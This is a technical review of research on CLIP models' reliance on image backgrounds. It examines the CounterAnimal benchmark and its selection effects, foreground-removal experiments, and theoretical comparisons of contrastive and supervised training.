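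The other sign is that other CLIP models recognise some animals better on the supposedly harder background. The selector recognises 84.47% of the beavers in water and 67.00% of those on grass, a drop of 17.47 points. The LAION-400M ViT-B/16 recognises 75.73% in water and 85.00% on grass, a gain of 9.27 points. The larger ViT-L/14 trained on the same data also does slightly better on grass, by 2.71 points. For the hyena, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 does 3.41 points better on the supposedly harder background. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may have overfitted the selector for these two animals.

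Judging by the reported percentages, each group of beaver photos has only about 100 images, so each of the two drops could be off by roughly 11 points either way. The change of sign is therefore weak evidence that the larger model handles beavers on grass better than beavers in water, and better evidence that the selector's 17-point drop was partly luck. The beaver was also one of the animals for which the search of web images found the counter background at least as often as the common one.

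Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues give results by animal for four CLIP models besides the selector, and the drop is negative in only four of the 180 combinations of model and animal. About half would be negative if the selector's results were due to chance and no other model shared them. So the counter photos are harder for CLIP models in general, whether because of their backgrounds or for some other reason.

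### ImageNet-A and adversarial filtering

ImageNet-A, the precedent for CounterAnimal, leaves out every photo that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. This method, called adversarial filtering, has a stronger selection effect than choosing whole backgrounds.

In the invented example, the selector gets 60% of photos right. Adversarial filtering keeps only the 40% it gets wrong, so its accuracy falls to 0%, even if its mistakes are scattered at random. On those photos, the related model scores 30% and the less closely related model scores 48%. All three had the same accuracy before filtering, but the test now ranks them by how few mistakes they share with the selector.

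CounterAnimal keeps all the suitable photos on a chosen background, including those the selecting model classified correctly. Random mistakes therefore partly cancel out within a group, which limits the inflation to a few points in most cases. CLIP's 74-point lead over a ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A is much more exposed to selection than any result on CounterAnimal. But if we discount that lead because an ImageNet model chose the photos, we should also consider how selection affects the ImageNet models' lead on CounterAnimal.

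Researchers have studied this problem more directly in language tests. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered several test sets with AFLite, an algorithm that removes examples that simple classifiers can predict from a model's embeddings. The study used different models as the "adversary", the counterpart of a selector model, and compared how other models ranked before and after filtering.

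Filtering with a stronger adversary lowered the scores of every model tested. On MNLI and SNLI, two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the strongest filtering left all the models between about 35% and 45% accuracy. Within such a narrow range, a few more correct answers can change a model's rank considerably. The rankings were also very sensitive to the choice of adversary, and the filtered test could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the adversary.

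These findings concern text and the filtering of individual examples, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to CounterAnimal. Scores on CounterAnimal also vary much more, with counter accuracy ranging from about 37% to 84% for fully trained CLIP models. But the two versions of CounterAnimal show the same pattern, in which models tend to do worse on a test when a related model helped select its photos.

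### How the claims changed

The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper, posted in March 2024, did not include CounterAnimal-I. They wrote in its abstract that "single-modal models trained on ImageNet are more robust than CLIPs", and in its conclusion that CLIP was even less robust than conventional ImageNet models.

The claim is narrower in the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The new abstract describes the spurious features in CounterAnimal as having "limited influence for ImageNet models", so the comparison now concerns those features rather than robustness in general.

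The discussion changed in the same way. The preprint said the ImageNet models' smaller drops might contradict the common belief that CLIP is more robust. The published paper says they suggest that CounterAnimal captures features specific to CLIP.

The change is partly one of emphasis. The preprint already limited some of its statements to the correlations that CounterAnimal captures, and the published paper still concludes that CLIP models don't always generalise better than ImageNet models. CounterAnimal-I supports that cautious conclusion but not the preprint's more general claim, because which kind of model does better depends on the test.

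Even the new wording goes somewhat too far, because the 15 ImageNet models lose an average of 14 points on CounterAnimal. The photos are harder for CLIP models, but whatever makes them hard affects ImageNet models too.

The earlier claim still appears on the project's website, which repeats the preprint's abstract. Other researchers often cite the test for a different point. *SwordBench*, for example, presents the drop as evidence that CLIP relies partly on the background. The reversal doesn't contradict that point, because the point concerns only CLIP, and all 28 CLIP models also lose between 9 and 21 points on CounterAnimal-I.

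## How much of the drop comes from the background itself?

A model's drop on CounterAnimal can have at least three causes. The model may rely on the background. It may be less accurate in general, which usually makes the drop larger in percentage points. Or the counter photos may show the animals less clearly, for example because the animals are smaller, half hidden or in an unusual pose. In the most direct test so far, removing the background eliminated a little under half of the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and almost none of it for some other CLIP models.

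### Equally accurate models

ImageNet models are usually more accurate than CLIP models with the same backbone, even on the common photos, so comparing their drops partly compares their accuracy. One way to avoid this is to pair models with nearly the same accuracy on the common photos, regardless of backbone. Wang and colleagues don't do this, but the accuracies they report make it possible.

| Test | ImageNet model | Common → counter | CLIP model | Common → counter | Smaller drop (points) |
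|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal | VGG-11 | 73.37% → 56.12% | ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.08% → 56.56% | CLIP, by 0.7 |
| CounterAnimal | ResNet-50 | 81.44% → 66.07% | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.23% → 66.27% | ImageNet, by 0.6 |
| CounterAnimal | ViT-B/16 | 84.97% → 74.98% | ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.38% → 70.28% | ImageNet, by 5.1 |
| CounterAnimal | ConvNeXt-L | 89.12% → 81.47% | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.29% → 79.90% | ImageNet, by 1.7 |
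| CounterAnimal-I | ResNet-101 | 82.35% → 59.46% | ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 81.67% → 67.55% | CLIP, by 8.8 |

On CounterAnimal, the ImageNet models' advantage is at most about 5 points in these pairs, and it disappears in two of them. When the models shared a backbone, it was between 4.4 and 11 points, excluding the model used to select the photos. The ranking still reverses on CounterAnimal-I, whose photos were selected using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. CLIP's advantage there is 3.8 points when the ImageNet and DFN-2B versions of ViT-B/16 are compared. It looks much larger in the comparison with the ResNet-101, but that pair is less fair because the ResNet-101 is closely related to the ResNet-50.

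Results for single pairs depend on which models happen to match. For a broader comparison, a straight line fitted to the 15 ImageNet models can be used to predict counter accuracy on CounterAnimal from common accuracy. CLIP models that share neither the selector's backbone nor its training data fall an average of 1.5 points below this line. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is furthest below, by 3.8 points, while OpenAI's ResNet-101 is 2.4 points above.

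The line also helps break down the differences in drop between models with the same backbone. The LAION-2B ViT-B/16 drops 10.0 points more than the ImageNet version, and its lower accuracy on the common photos predicts about 5.7 of those points. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 drops 6.5 points more than the ImageNet version, and its lower accuracy predicts 5.8 of them. The DFN-2B version is as accurate as the ImageNet model on the common photos, so accuracy explains none of the extra 4.4 points it drops.

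Wang and colleagues made a similar adjustment using effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy falls above or below a fitted trend, with the common group as the standard test. They fitted separate lines to the CLIP and ImageNet models and report that their conclusions still hold. The ImageNet models do still lead on CounterAnimal after adjusting for accuracy, but only modestly.

Matching models on accuracy may pair a model that relies on usual backgrounds with one that is better at recognising the animals themselves, because the first model gets some of its common accuracy from the backgrounds.

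Another problem with the comparison is that only the ImageNet models trained on these labels. Class names that a CLIP model can't link to the right animals can make its drop look too small. For example, a CLIP model might score 92% on common photos and 76% on counter photos for 40 of the animals, but always get the other five wrong because it can't link their names to the animals. Its averages over all 45 would be 81.8% and 67.6%, a drop of 14.2 points, compared with 16 points for the animals it can name. An ImageNet model with the same averages might recognise all 45 animals moderately well, so the two models would be less alike than their accuracies suggest.

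### Removing the background

The most direct way to test how much the background matters is to remove it and see whether the two groups become equally easy to classify. Rubinstein and colleagues did this with HQES, a segmentation model that outlines every object in a photo without identifying it. For each object, they painted everything outside the outline grey, cropped the photo to a square around the object and enlarged it to the classifier's usual input size. They then gave the classifier only the object that seemed most likely to be the animal.

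For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the drop shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. It should have shrunk to about zero if the background caused all of it. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds play a part but may not be the main reason the counter photos are harder.

To decide which of the outlined objects was the animal, the researchers' main method picked the one that gave the true label the highest probability. This could raise accuracy unfairly, because a patch of water might make "water snake" more likely than the snake itself does. They checked for this on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, for which the correct outlines are available. The method chose something other than the bird in five of 100 sampled images.

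They also chose the object without the true label, based on how uncertain several CLIP models were about each candidate. The drop on CounterAnimal was then 8.8 points, so using the true label had little effect. The quality of the outlines mattered more. With FT-Dinosaur, which divides each photo into a fixed number of regions, the drop shrank only to 12.7 points, even with the true label.

The fall from 15.0 to 8.5 points is only a rough estimate of the background's effect. Cropping and enlarging the photo makes a small animal bigger, so some of the improvement may come from size. On the other hand, HQES may draw worse outlines around camouflaged animals. If the counter group has more camouflaged animals, bad outlines could account for part of the remaining 8.5 points.

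A second experiment used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the animal's outline as an extra input but still receives the background. With the outline, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.4% on the common group and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the counter group, so the drop shrank from 17.0 to 15.2 points. The gap did not shrink when measured in odds. The odds of a correct answer were 2.3 times as high on common photos as on counter photos without the outline, and 2.4 times as high with it. These results don't rule out background reliance, because AlphaCLIP may still use the background.

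Rubinstein and colleagues repeated the grey-background test on the other CLIP models from the original study, and every one still had a drop of more than 5 points. Removing the background made almost no difference to the drop for two strong models, which stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B.

If the counter photos are 6 to 10 points harder even without their backgrounds, a model with a drop of that size on CounterAnimal may rely on the background very little. The ImageNet ViT-B/16, with a drop of 9.99 points, could be such a model. But the test covered only CLIP models, so it can't show whether background reliance explains the difference between CLIP and ImageNet models.

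### Cropping to the animal

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, tested models on CounterAnimal with a simpler kind of foreground-only image. They cropped each photo to a box drawn around the animal by an object detector, which leaves some background in the corners and between the legs. They also made background-only images by blanking out the animal. Each cell below gives the percentages for the common and counter groups, with the drop in brackets.

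| Model | Whole photo | Cropped to the animal | Animal blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 83.51%, 68.04% (15.47) | 81.59%, 68.36% (13.23) | 70.16%, 52.96% (17.20) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 92.97%, 84.32% (8.65) | 91.98%, 84.55% (7.43) | 77.23%, 67.77% (9.46) |
| SigLIP 2 | 95.50%, 89.36% (6.14) | 94.19%, 88.44% (5.75) | 84.01%, 75.89% (8.12) |
| BioCLIP | 82.45%, 78.36% (4.09) | 78.55%, 74.28% (4.27) | 61.20%, 58.15% (3.05) |

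SigLIP 2 is a newer CLIP-like model, and BioCLIP specialises in living things. The accuracies are much higher than in the original study, where OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 69.13% and 45.62%. This suggests that the models chose among the 45 animals in CounterAnimal instead of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They would have had fewer similar labels to choose from, so these drops aren't comparable with the earlier ones, though the columns can still be compared with each other.

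Cropping to the animal removed only about 14% of the drop for both of OpenAI's models. For the ViT-B/32, the drop shrank mostly because accuracy on the common photos fell by 1.9 points, while accuracy on the counter photos rose by 0.3 points. The surroundings had evidently been helping the model on the common photos more than misleading it on the counter photos.

The grey-background test removed 43% of the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, three times as much as cropping did. The background left inside the boxes and the shorter list of labels may each explain some of the difference. Some animals, such as thin spiders, are also hard for the detector to find.

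### What a blank shape gives away

With the animal blanked out, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 still identified it in 70% of the common photos, compared with about 2% for guessing among 45 animals. But the blank area keeps the animal's outline, so a model can still see a bird's long legs or curved neck. The result therefore doesn't show that the background alone identifies most animals.

On other datasets, Janouskova and colleagues measured how much an object's outline reveals about its class by training classifiers on images with the object removed. On photos of 120 dog breeds, where the background is a weak clue to the breed, accuracy was 51.34% when the blank area followed the dog's outline and 7.76% when it was a rectangle. On a small set of ImageNet objects against almost uniform backgrounds, accuracy was 67.88% with the outline and 24.24% with the rectangle.

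These classifiers were trained on blanked-out images and zero-shot CLIP was not, so CLIP may get less from the outlines. The larger drop for OpenAI's models and SigLIP 2 in the last column of the table still has two possible explanations. The common backgrounds may be more informative, or the animals may have more recognisable outlines in the common photos. A vulture with its wings spread against the sky is easier to recognise from its shape than one sitting in a tree. Blanking out a rectangle around the animal would help separate these explanations, although the rectangle's size and proportions would still give a little information about the animal.

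### Are the counter photos simply harder?

Janouskova and colleagues also criticise how CounterAnimal was built. They point out that distance often changes with the background, because people usually photograph birds in the sky from farther away. They also show green iguanas that even a person would struggle to find among green leaves. Because the groups depend only on the selector's accuracy, leaves could become the iguana's counter background even if the selector ignored backgrounds. They report many duplicate photos and some in which the animal isn't visible, despite the manual checks by Wang and colleagues.

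But how much harder the counter photos are depends on the model. BioCLIP and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 have almost the same accuracy on the common photos, 82.45% and 83.51%. On the counter photos, BioCLIP scores 78.36% and ViT-B/32 scores 68.04%. Unrecognisable animals therefore can't account for most of ViT-B/32's 15-point drop.

BioCLIP's advantage could mean that it relies less on the background. Its training data may also include more photos of wild animals in awkward poses or natural hiding places, which would make the counter photos less unusual for it. Cropping doesn't reduce BioCLIP's drop, so the surroundings outside the box seem to contribute little to that drop. Comparing models with such different training can show that the counter photos are recognisable, but not which feature makes them harder for the other models.

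### Size and position

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) varied the size and position of objects separately from the background. They cut objects out of ImageNet photos along their bounding boxes and used an image-editing model to fill the holes. They then pasted each object into either its own photo or a random one, at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner. Every image was 224 pixels wide.

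The results below are for centred objects. They compare a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B, fine-tuned on ImageNet labels.

| Object size | Share of the image | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background | CLIP ViT-B, own background | CLIP ViT-B, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 1/4 | 65.87% | 46.58% | 71.31% | 46.43% |
| 84 × 84 | about 1/7 | 56.46% | 28.44% | 63.65% | 28.56% |
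| 56 × 56 | 1/16 | 38.62% | 8.71% | 44.78% | 7.15% |

Object size has a large effect even when the background stays the same. Shrinking the object from 112 to 56 pixels on its own background lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 27 points. Moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy by only 1.7 points at the largest size and 6.1 at the smallest. If animals in the counter photos tend to be smaller, models will do worse on them even without relying on the background.

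The background also matters more when the object is small. Replacing it lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by 19 points at the largest object size and by 30 at the smallest. The odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 2.2 for large objects and 6.6 for small ones.

It is hard to assign a fixed share of any drop to the background, because the background's effect depends on the size of the object. For the ResNet-50, replacing the background of a large object causes a drop of 19.3 points, and shrinking the object on its original background causes a drop of 27.3. Doing both causes a drop of 57.2 points, which is 10.6 more than the two drops added together. Those extra points come from combining a small object with a strange background, and whether they count as an effect of size or of the background is a matter of definition.

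CounterAnimal's animals should be much larger than these objects, because Wang and colleagues tried to keep only photos in which the animal filled most of the frame. Size therefore probably has less effect in CounterAnimal. The pasted boxes also include a rectangle of the old background, which looks unnatural on the new one.

The drop also depends on the new background. Fatima and colleagues built a second test with backgrounds from ten classes that models can often recognise from the background alone, such as volleyball and snorkel, and put dogs and a turtle in front of them. ConvNeXt-Base, an ImageNet model with extra training data, recognised 83.2% of the large objects on their own backgrounds but only 45.4% on the misleading ones. In the main test, which used random backgrounds, its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 67.4%.

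The CLIP-trained ViT-B loses more than the ResNet-50 when the background changes, but this isn't good evidence that CLIP training increases background reliance. The two models have different architectures, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with stronger data augmentation loses almost as much for the smallest objects (36.0 points, compared with 37.6 for the ViT-B). The ViT-B's further training on ImageNet's labels could also have changed how it uses backgrounds.

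### Adding noise instead

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) reported evidence of background reliance in zero-shot CLIP models two years before CounterAnimal. The study added random noise to each photo everywhere outside the parts that define the object. The animal's size and pose stayed the same, which avoids the main weakness of comparing different photos.

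To find the defining parts, the researchers used an image model trained to resist small adversarial changes to identify the five internal features that best predicted each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Crowd workers looked at example images for each feature and voted on whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. They classified 4,370 features as core and 630 as spurious. The areas of a photo where a core feature was active then served as a rough mask.

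Singla and colleagues tested 42 models on the resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M. They describe zero-shot CLIP transformers as highly susceptible to spurious features. They found that models with the same accuracy on clean photos could differ greatly in accuracy once the noise was added, so clean accuracy alone doesn't show how much a model relies on the background.

The test also has a selection problem, because its masks are based on the features one model used. If that model recognises a bird by its head, the mask may leave out the feet, and the noise will cover a part of the bird that CLIP might have used. Noise is also unlike any natural background, so a model may fail because the image looks strange rather than because the background is missing. The finding adds to the evidence that CLIP models use more than the object, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary change of background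 would cause errors.

### Using the background without depending on it

Both Singla et al. and Janouskova et al. argue against ignoring the background entirely. In one example from Singla et al., a flame is so bright that it hides the matchstick, but the flame is good evidence that a matchstick is there. Janouskova et al. show a photo in which a dog is nearly impossible to identify without seeing its owners.

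Janouskova and colleagues classify each photo twice, once as a whole and once cropped to the object, and combine the answers. The simplest rule is to accept the answer with the higher confidence. A more cautious rule is to accept the crop's answer if its confidence is above a threshold, and consider the whole photo only if it isn't.

The cautious rule is much safer when backgrounds are badly misleading. In Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures, each breed has its own background in training, and the test swaps the backgrounds between breeds. A classifier trained on whole pictures scored 43.20%, and one trained on crops scored 91.31%. Using the more confident classifier's answer scored 76.66%, because the whole-picture classifier was often confidently wrong. The cautious rule scored 91.26%.

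Evidence that the background adds useful information is weaker. On 226 photos of objects in unusual places, such as a volleyball on snow, combining separate classifiers for the object and the background raised accuracy from 81.33% to as much as 90.44%. But the detector used the true label to help find the object. Without the label, combining classifiers for the whole photo, the object and the background gave 83.63%. Combining two classifiers trained on whole photos gave 82.89%, so most of the remaining gain could come simply from combining classifiers.

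The paper reports that the method raises BioCLIP's accuracy on photos of fungi from 18.62% to 37.80%. That can't be right if the scores use the same measure. The combined answer is always either the answer from the whole photo or the answer from the crop, so its accuracy can't exceed the sum of their accuracies. The whole photo gives 18.62% and the crop 16.87%, so the maximum is 35.49%, even if the two are never right about the same photo.

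On CounterAnimal, taking the more confident answer raised the ViT-B/32's accuracy from 83.51% to 85.69% on the common group and from 68.04% to 68.58% on the counter group. Its drop grew from 15.47 to 17.11 points because the common group gained more. SigLIP 2 gained 0.17 points on the common group but lost 1.16 on the counter group, which makes it less useful to anyone who needs it to recognise animals in unusual places.

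## Why would training on images and captions teach a model to use backgrounds?

CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, and the background can be as useful for this as the animal in the photo. If most photos captioned "polar bear" show snow, the model can match them better by moving its embedding of snow closer to those words. Training on labels has the same weakness. Researchers disagree about whether captions reduce it, and two groups have reached opposite conclusions from nearly the same mathematical model.

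### The contrastive loss

Training adjusts a CLIP model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it matches the images and captions in a batch. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and caption j, multiplied by the scaling factor. For each image, softmax converts its similarities to all the captions into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the true caption's probability:

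lossᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

A second loss does the same for each caption across all the images, and training minimises the average of the two.

Suppose a model can't yet tell polar bears from sheep and has to match a polar bear photo to one of two captions, "polar bear" or "sheep". It gives each a probability of 50%, so the loss is 0.69. Now suppose the model learns to score "polar bear" 2 points above "sheep" when it detects snow, and 2 points below when it doesn't. The loss falls to 0.13 for a polar bear on snow and rises to 2.13 for one on grass. If 95% of the polar bears are on snow, the average loss falls to 0.23, even though the model still doesn't use the bear's appearance.

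*SAGE* (2025) describes the same problem with birds. The caption "a photo of a landbird" mentions the bird but not the land behind it. If many such captions accompany photos of birds on land, the model may associate the words with the land. It may then match a photo of a waterbird on land to the landbird caption.

But the loss also compares each photo with the captions of similar photos. If a batch contains photos captioned "polar bear asleep" and "polar bear yawning", both taken on snow, the model can't use the snow to tell which caption belongs to which photo, so it has to use the bear. The dispute is largely about how much this second effect matters.

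### A model with one object and one background

Wang and colleagues studied the problem mathematically by reducing each image to two numbers, one for the object and one for the background. The last column gives the values for the worked example below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| y | The label, +1 (polar bear) or −1 (sheep), equally often | – |
| a | The type of background, +1 (snow) or −1 (grass) | – |
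| p_spu | The probability in training that a equals y | 0.95 |
| z_inv | The object feature, normally distributed around y | – |
| σ_inv | The standard deviation of the object feature | 1 |
| z_spu | The background feature, normally distributed around μ_spu × a | – |
| μ_spu | The strength of the background, where the object's strength is 1 | 2 |
| σ_spu | The standard deviation of the background feature | 0.5 |

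In the test data, the background is independent of the label, so half of the polar bears are on grass.

The encoders are linear, which means that they only multiply their inputs by matrices of weights, W_I for images and W_T for text. Wang and colleagues also replaced the logarithmic loss with a linear version that earlier theoretical work had used:

L = 1/(2n(n−1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [(sᵢⱼ − sᵢᵢ) + (sⱼᵢ − sᵢᵢ)] + (ρ/2) × ‖W_Iᵀ W_T‖²

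Here n is the number of image–caption pairs. The sum falls when true pairs become more similar and false pairs less similar. The last term, scaled by ρ, keeps the encoders' weights from growing without limit.

After training with this simpler loss, the similarity between an image and a text is approximately a weighted sum of products of one image feature and one text feature. Each product's weight is the covariance of its two features in the training pairs, which measures how strongly they vary together. Snow tends to appear in images whose captions include "polar bear", so the product of those two features gets a positive weight. Snow in an image then raises its similarity to the text "a photo of a polar bear", even though the word "snow" isn't in that text.

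### Theorem 1

The theorem concerns a large training set in which images and texts have at least on the order of n dimensions. It has three further conditions:

- The object feature varies more than the background feature (σ_inv > σ_spu), and σ_inv stays roughly constant as the training set grows.
- The background almost always agrees with the label in training, with p_spu approaching 1.
- The background is strong enough that μ_spu ≥ (σ_inv² + 2)/2, which is always at least 1, the strength of the object.

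Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, zero-shot classification satisfies two bounds:

Error where background and label disagree ≥ 1 − Φ(κ₁) − o(1)

Accuracy where background and label agree ≥ 1 − Φ(κ₂) − o(1)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The other two quantities are

κ₁ = (σ_inv² + 2 − 2μ_spu p_spu) ÷ √D

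κ₂ = (−2μ_spu p_spu − σ_inv²) ÷ √D

D = (1 + σ_inv²)² σ_inv² + (2μ_spu p_spu − 1)² σ_spu²

With the example values, the third condition requires a background strength of at least 1.5, and 2 satisfies it. D is 4 + 2.8² × 0.25 = 5.96, and its square root is 2.44. So κ₁ = (3 − 3.8)/2.44 = −0.33, and the error for mismatched backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass, is at least about 63%, which is worse than a coin toss. κ₂ = −4.8/2.44 = −1.97, and the accuracy for matching backgrounds is at least about 97%. These figures leave out the o(1) terms, so they describe very large training sets.

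The published formula appears to contain two mistakes. Under the data model, the covariance between label and background is μ_spu(2p_spu − 1), but the proof uses 2μ_spu p_spu − 1. The proof also centres the mismatched background on −1 instead of −μ_spu. Neither mistake matters when μ_spu is 1. In the example, correcting both raises the error for mismatched backgrounds to about 77% and the accuracy for matching ones to above 99%, so the conclusion still holds.

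### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that contrastive training doesn't by itself prevent a model from relying on backgrounds. The theorem doesn't give a matching bound for supervised training, so it can't show which method is more robust.

Even the best possible classifier for the same training data would get most of the mismatched photos wrong. In the example, the two types of background are so distinct that this classifier could identify them almost perfectly. Snow would therefore favour "polar bear" by 19 to 1 (95% against 5%), and grass would favour "sheep" by as much. To outweigh grass, the object feature would have to exceed 1.47, which happens for only 32% of polar bears. The classifier would get the other 68% of mismatched photos wrong, compared with 63% in the theorem as stated and 77% after the corrections. Errors of this size come mainly from the training data and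 aren't evidence of a fault specific to CLIP.

Wang and colleagues describe a background as strong when it takes up a relatively large part of the image, which is more likely with a distant bear on an ice sheet than with a portrait. Backgrounds also don't always agree with the label. In their search of web images, the polar bear counts were close to the 95% in the example, but arctic foxes appeared on snow and grass about equally often.

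Their broader claim, that the CLIP objective offers no additional robustness over supervised training, therefore depends on experiments.

### Objects on coloured backgrounds

For the first experiment, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO from nine object classes in COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photos. In training, 80% of the images in each class had that class's own background colour, and the other 20% had backgrounds drawn at random from ten other colours. In the test, each object appeared on one of eight colours other than its own, apparently those of the other classes.

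They then fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's CLIP models on these images in three ways. Two used the contrastive loss, one with captions that named only the object and the other with captions that named the object and the background colour. The third added a new classification layer to the image encoder and trained both on the labels.

| Backbone | Training on ColoredCOCO | Usual colours | Other colours |
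|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.67% | 68.33% |
| ResNet-50 | Captions naming the object | 95.67% | 0.78% |
| ResNet-50 | Captions naming object and colour | 94.11% | 0.22% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 94.44% | 5.33% |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.11% | 71.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | Captions naming the object | 97.89% | 21.00% |
| ViT-B/16 | Captions naming object and colour | 97.11% | 1.67% |
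| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 94.78% | 1.33% |

Random guessing would give about 11% accuracy. Most of the fine-tuned models score far below that on the other colours, which suggests that they usually predict the class associated with the colour. The contrastive loss doesn't stop a model from learning such a strong shortcut.

Whether the loss makes a difference is less clear. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on either kind of caption adds at most trivial robustness over training on labels. But on the other colours, the ViT-B/16 trained on captions naming the object is nearly 20 points more accurate than the one trained on labels, while the ResNet-50 trained on those captions is 4.6 points less accurate. This inconsistency is hard to interpret because there is only one figure per setting and no error bars.

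Before fine-tuning, the zero-shot models lost less than 2 points when the colours changed, probably because web photos don't tie these objects to these colours. The experiment shows how easily a small, biased dataset can make a CLIP model depend on the background. It doesn't reproduce CLIP's original training, in which the model learns about objects and backgrounds together from hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs.

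### Coloured digits

The failure on ColoredCOCO could also come from a text encoder that understands captions poorly. Wang and colleagues therefore ran simulations with coloured MNIST digits, replacing each caption with a perfect code for the digit and its colour. They varied the number of classes from two to ten, and how well shape and colour each predicted the label. Only two of the classes had a colour bias. One test assigned the colours at random, and another reversed the bias.

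The table shows the accuracies with two classes.

| Shape predicts label | Colour predicts label | Random colours, contrastive | Random colours, supervised | Reversed colours, contrastive | Reversed colours, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 87.42% | 86.44% | 81.87% | 80.22% |
| 90% | 90% | 71.56% | 71.62% | 50.08% | 50.13% |
| 75% | 75% | 65.06% | 65.01% | 43.18% | 43.76% |
| 75% | 90% | 53.73% | 53.89% | 16.42% | 17.14% |

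The reliability of shape and colour matters far more than the training method. Across all 24 settings, the two methods differ by at most about 4 points on the two biased classes. On average, the contrastive method is 0.8 points ahead with random colours and 0.4 points behind with reversed colours.

This near-tie is weak evidence about CLIP, because the "contrastive" method here is an ordinary classifier with a second output for the colour. Wang and colleagues argue that, with perfect captions, the contrastive loss can be treated as classifying the object and the background separately. But this classifier never has to match two images of the same class to two different captions, a task that could push a model to use the object.

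### The case for captions

That comparison is central to the opposing argument in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses the same linear encoders and loss, and Wang and colleagues later built on its setup. Its first data model also has one object feature and one background feature, but both have a strength of 1.

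Under these conditions, Xue and colleagues prove that contrastive training does better than supervised training. With σ_inv = 1 and a very large training set, the contrastive model correctly classifies at least 81% of the test images (no model could exceed 85%) and 69% of those with mismatched backgrounds. They take the supervised result from earlier work, which shows that a supervised model classifies at most two-thirds of all test images and one-third of the mismatched ones correctly.

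The two theorems use the same formula for the contrastive model and differ in the strength of the background. Keeping the other example values fixed and changing only μ_spu gives these accuracies:

| Background strength (μ_spu) | Background agrees with label | Background disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Xue and colleagues) | 92% | 70% |
| 1.5 (the minimum for Theorem 1) | 96% | 53% |
| 2 | 97% | 37% |

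Theorem 1 is compatible with the earlier result, because contrastive training can be more robust than supervised training when the background is no stronger than the object and still fail badly when the background is stronger. Even in the first row, the model loses 22 points when the background doesn't match the label.

Xue and colleagues attribute the advantage to variety within a class. Cows vary a lot in shape and colour, while grass is usually plain green. A supervised model relies on the grass because it is the more consistent clue. In contrastive training, the model has to match each cow with its own caption, and the differences between cows help it do so. In the formula, the object's weight is 1 + σ_inv², so it grows as the objects become more varied, while the background's weight stays the same.

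They describe a second mechanism, which depends on what appears in photos of other classes. Most photos of trees show green leaves, so a classifier trained on labels may treat green as part of being a tree. A photo labelled "wolf" might have a bare tree in the background, but the label gives the model no reason to learn about the tree. If a caption mentions the tree, contrastive training can teach the model to separate trees from the colour green. Similarly, captioned photos of snowy villages could teach a model that snow often appears without a polar bear.

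In the mathematical version of this second mechanism, each class has a misleading feature α times as strong as its true one. Each image also contains features of other classes, at a fraction β of their usual strength. With α = 10 and β = 1/3, supervised training gets at most 60% of the test images right, while contrastive training gets all of them right if there are more than 3,584 classes, according to the paper's formula. Captions from the whole web may cover that many classes, though CounterAnimal has only 45 animals.

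### What the captions mention

Both results assume that a caption mentions everything in the image, including how this cow differs from other cows. Xue and colleagues then removed details from the captions to see what would change.

In the model with one object and one background, accuracy on mismatched backgrounds depends on how fully the captions describe the object's appearance. With a background strength of 1 and the other example values, accuracy is about 70% when captions fully describe how the object varies. It falls to about 54% when they only name the object and the background, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Adding details about the background, such as the shade of grass, makes no difference.

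In the theoretical model with many classes, contrastive training does well only if captions mention things other than the main object. With α = 10, β = 1/3 and 10,000 classes, each additional feature has to appear in more than about 36% of the captions. The contrastive model classifies every test image correctly above that threshold and at most 50% of them below it. The jump is sharp because the theoretical model is simple, and accuracy would presumably change more gradually in real training. If captions contain only the class label, contrastive training loses its advantage over supervised training.

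Xue and colleagues tested the first of these predictions with coloured digits too, but varied how specific the captions were. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits appeared on one of three shades of blue, and 99.5% of the high digits on one of three shades of red. In the test, backgrounds were random. A specific caption encoded the exact digit or shade, and a vague one only its category. Contrastive training produced more robust models than supervised training when captions were specific enough about the digit. Making captions vaguer about the digit reduced robustness considerably, but making them vaguer about the shade had little effect.

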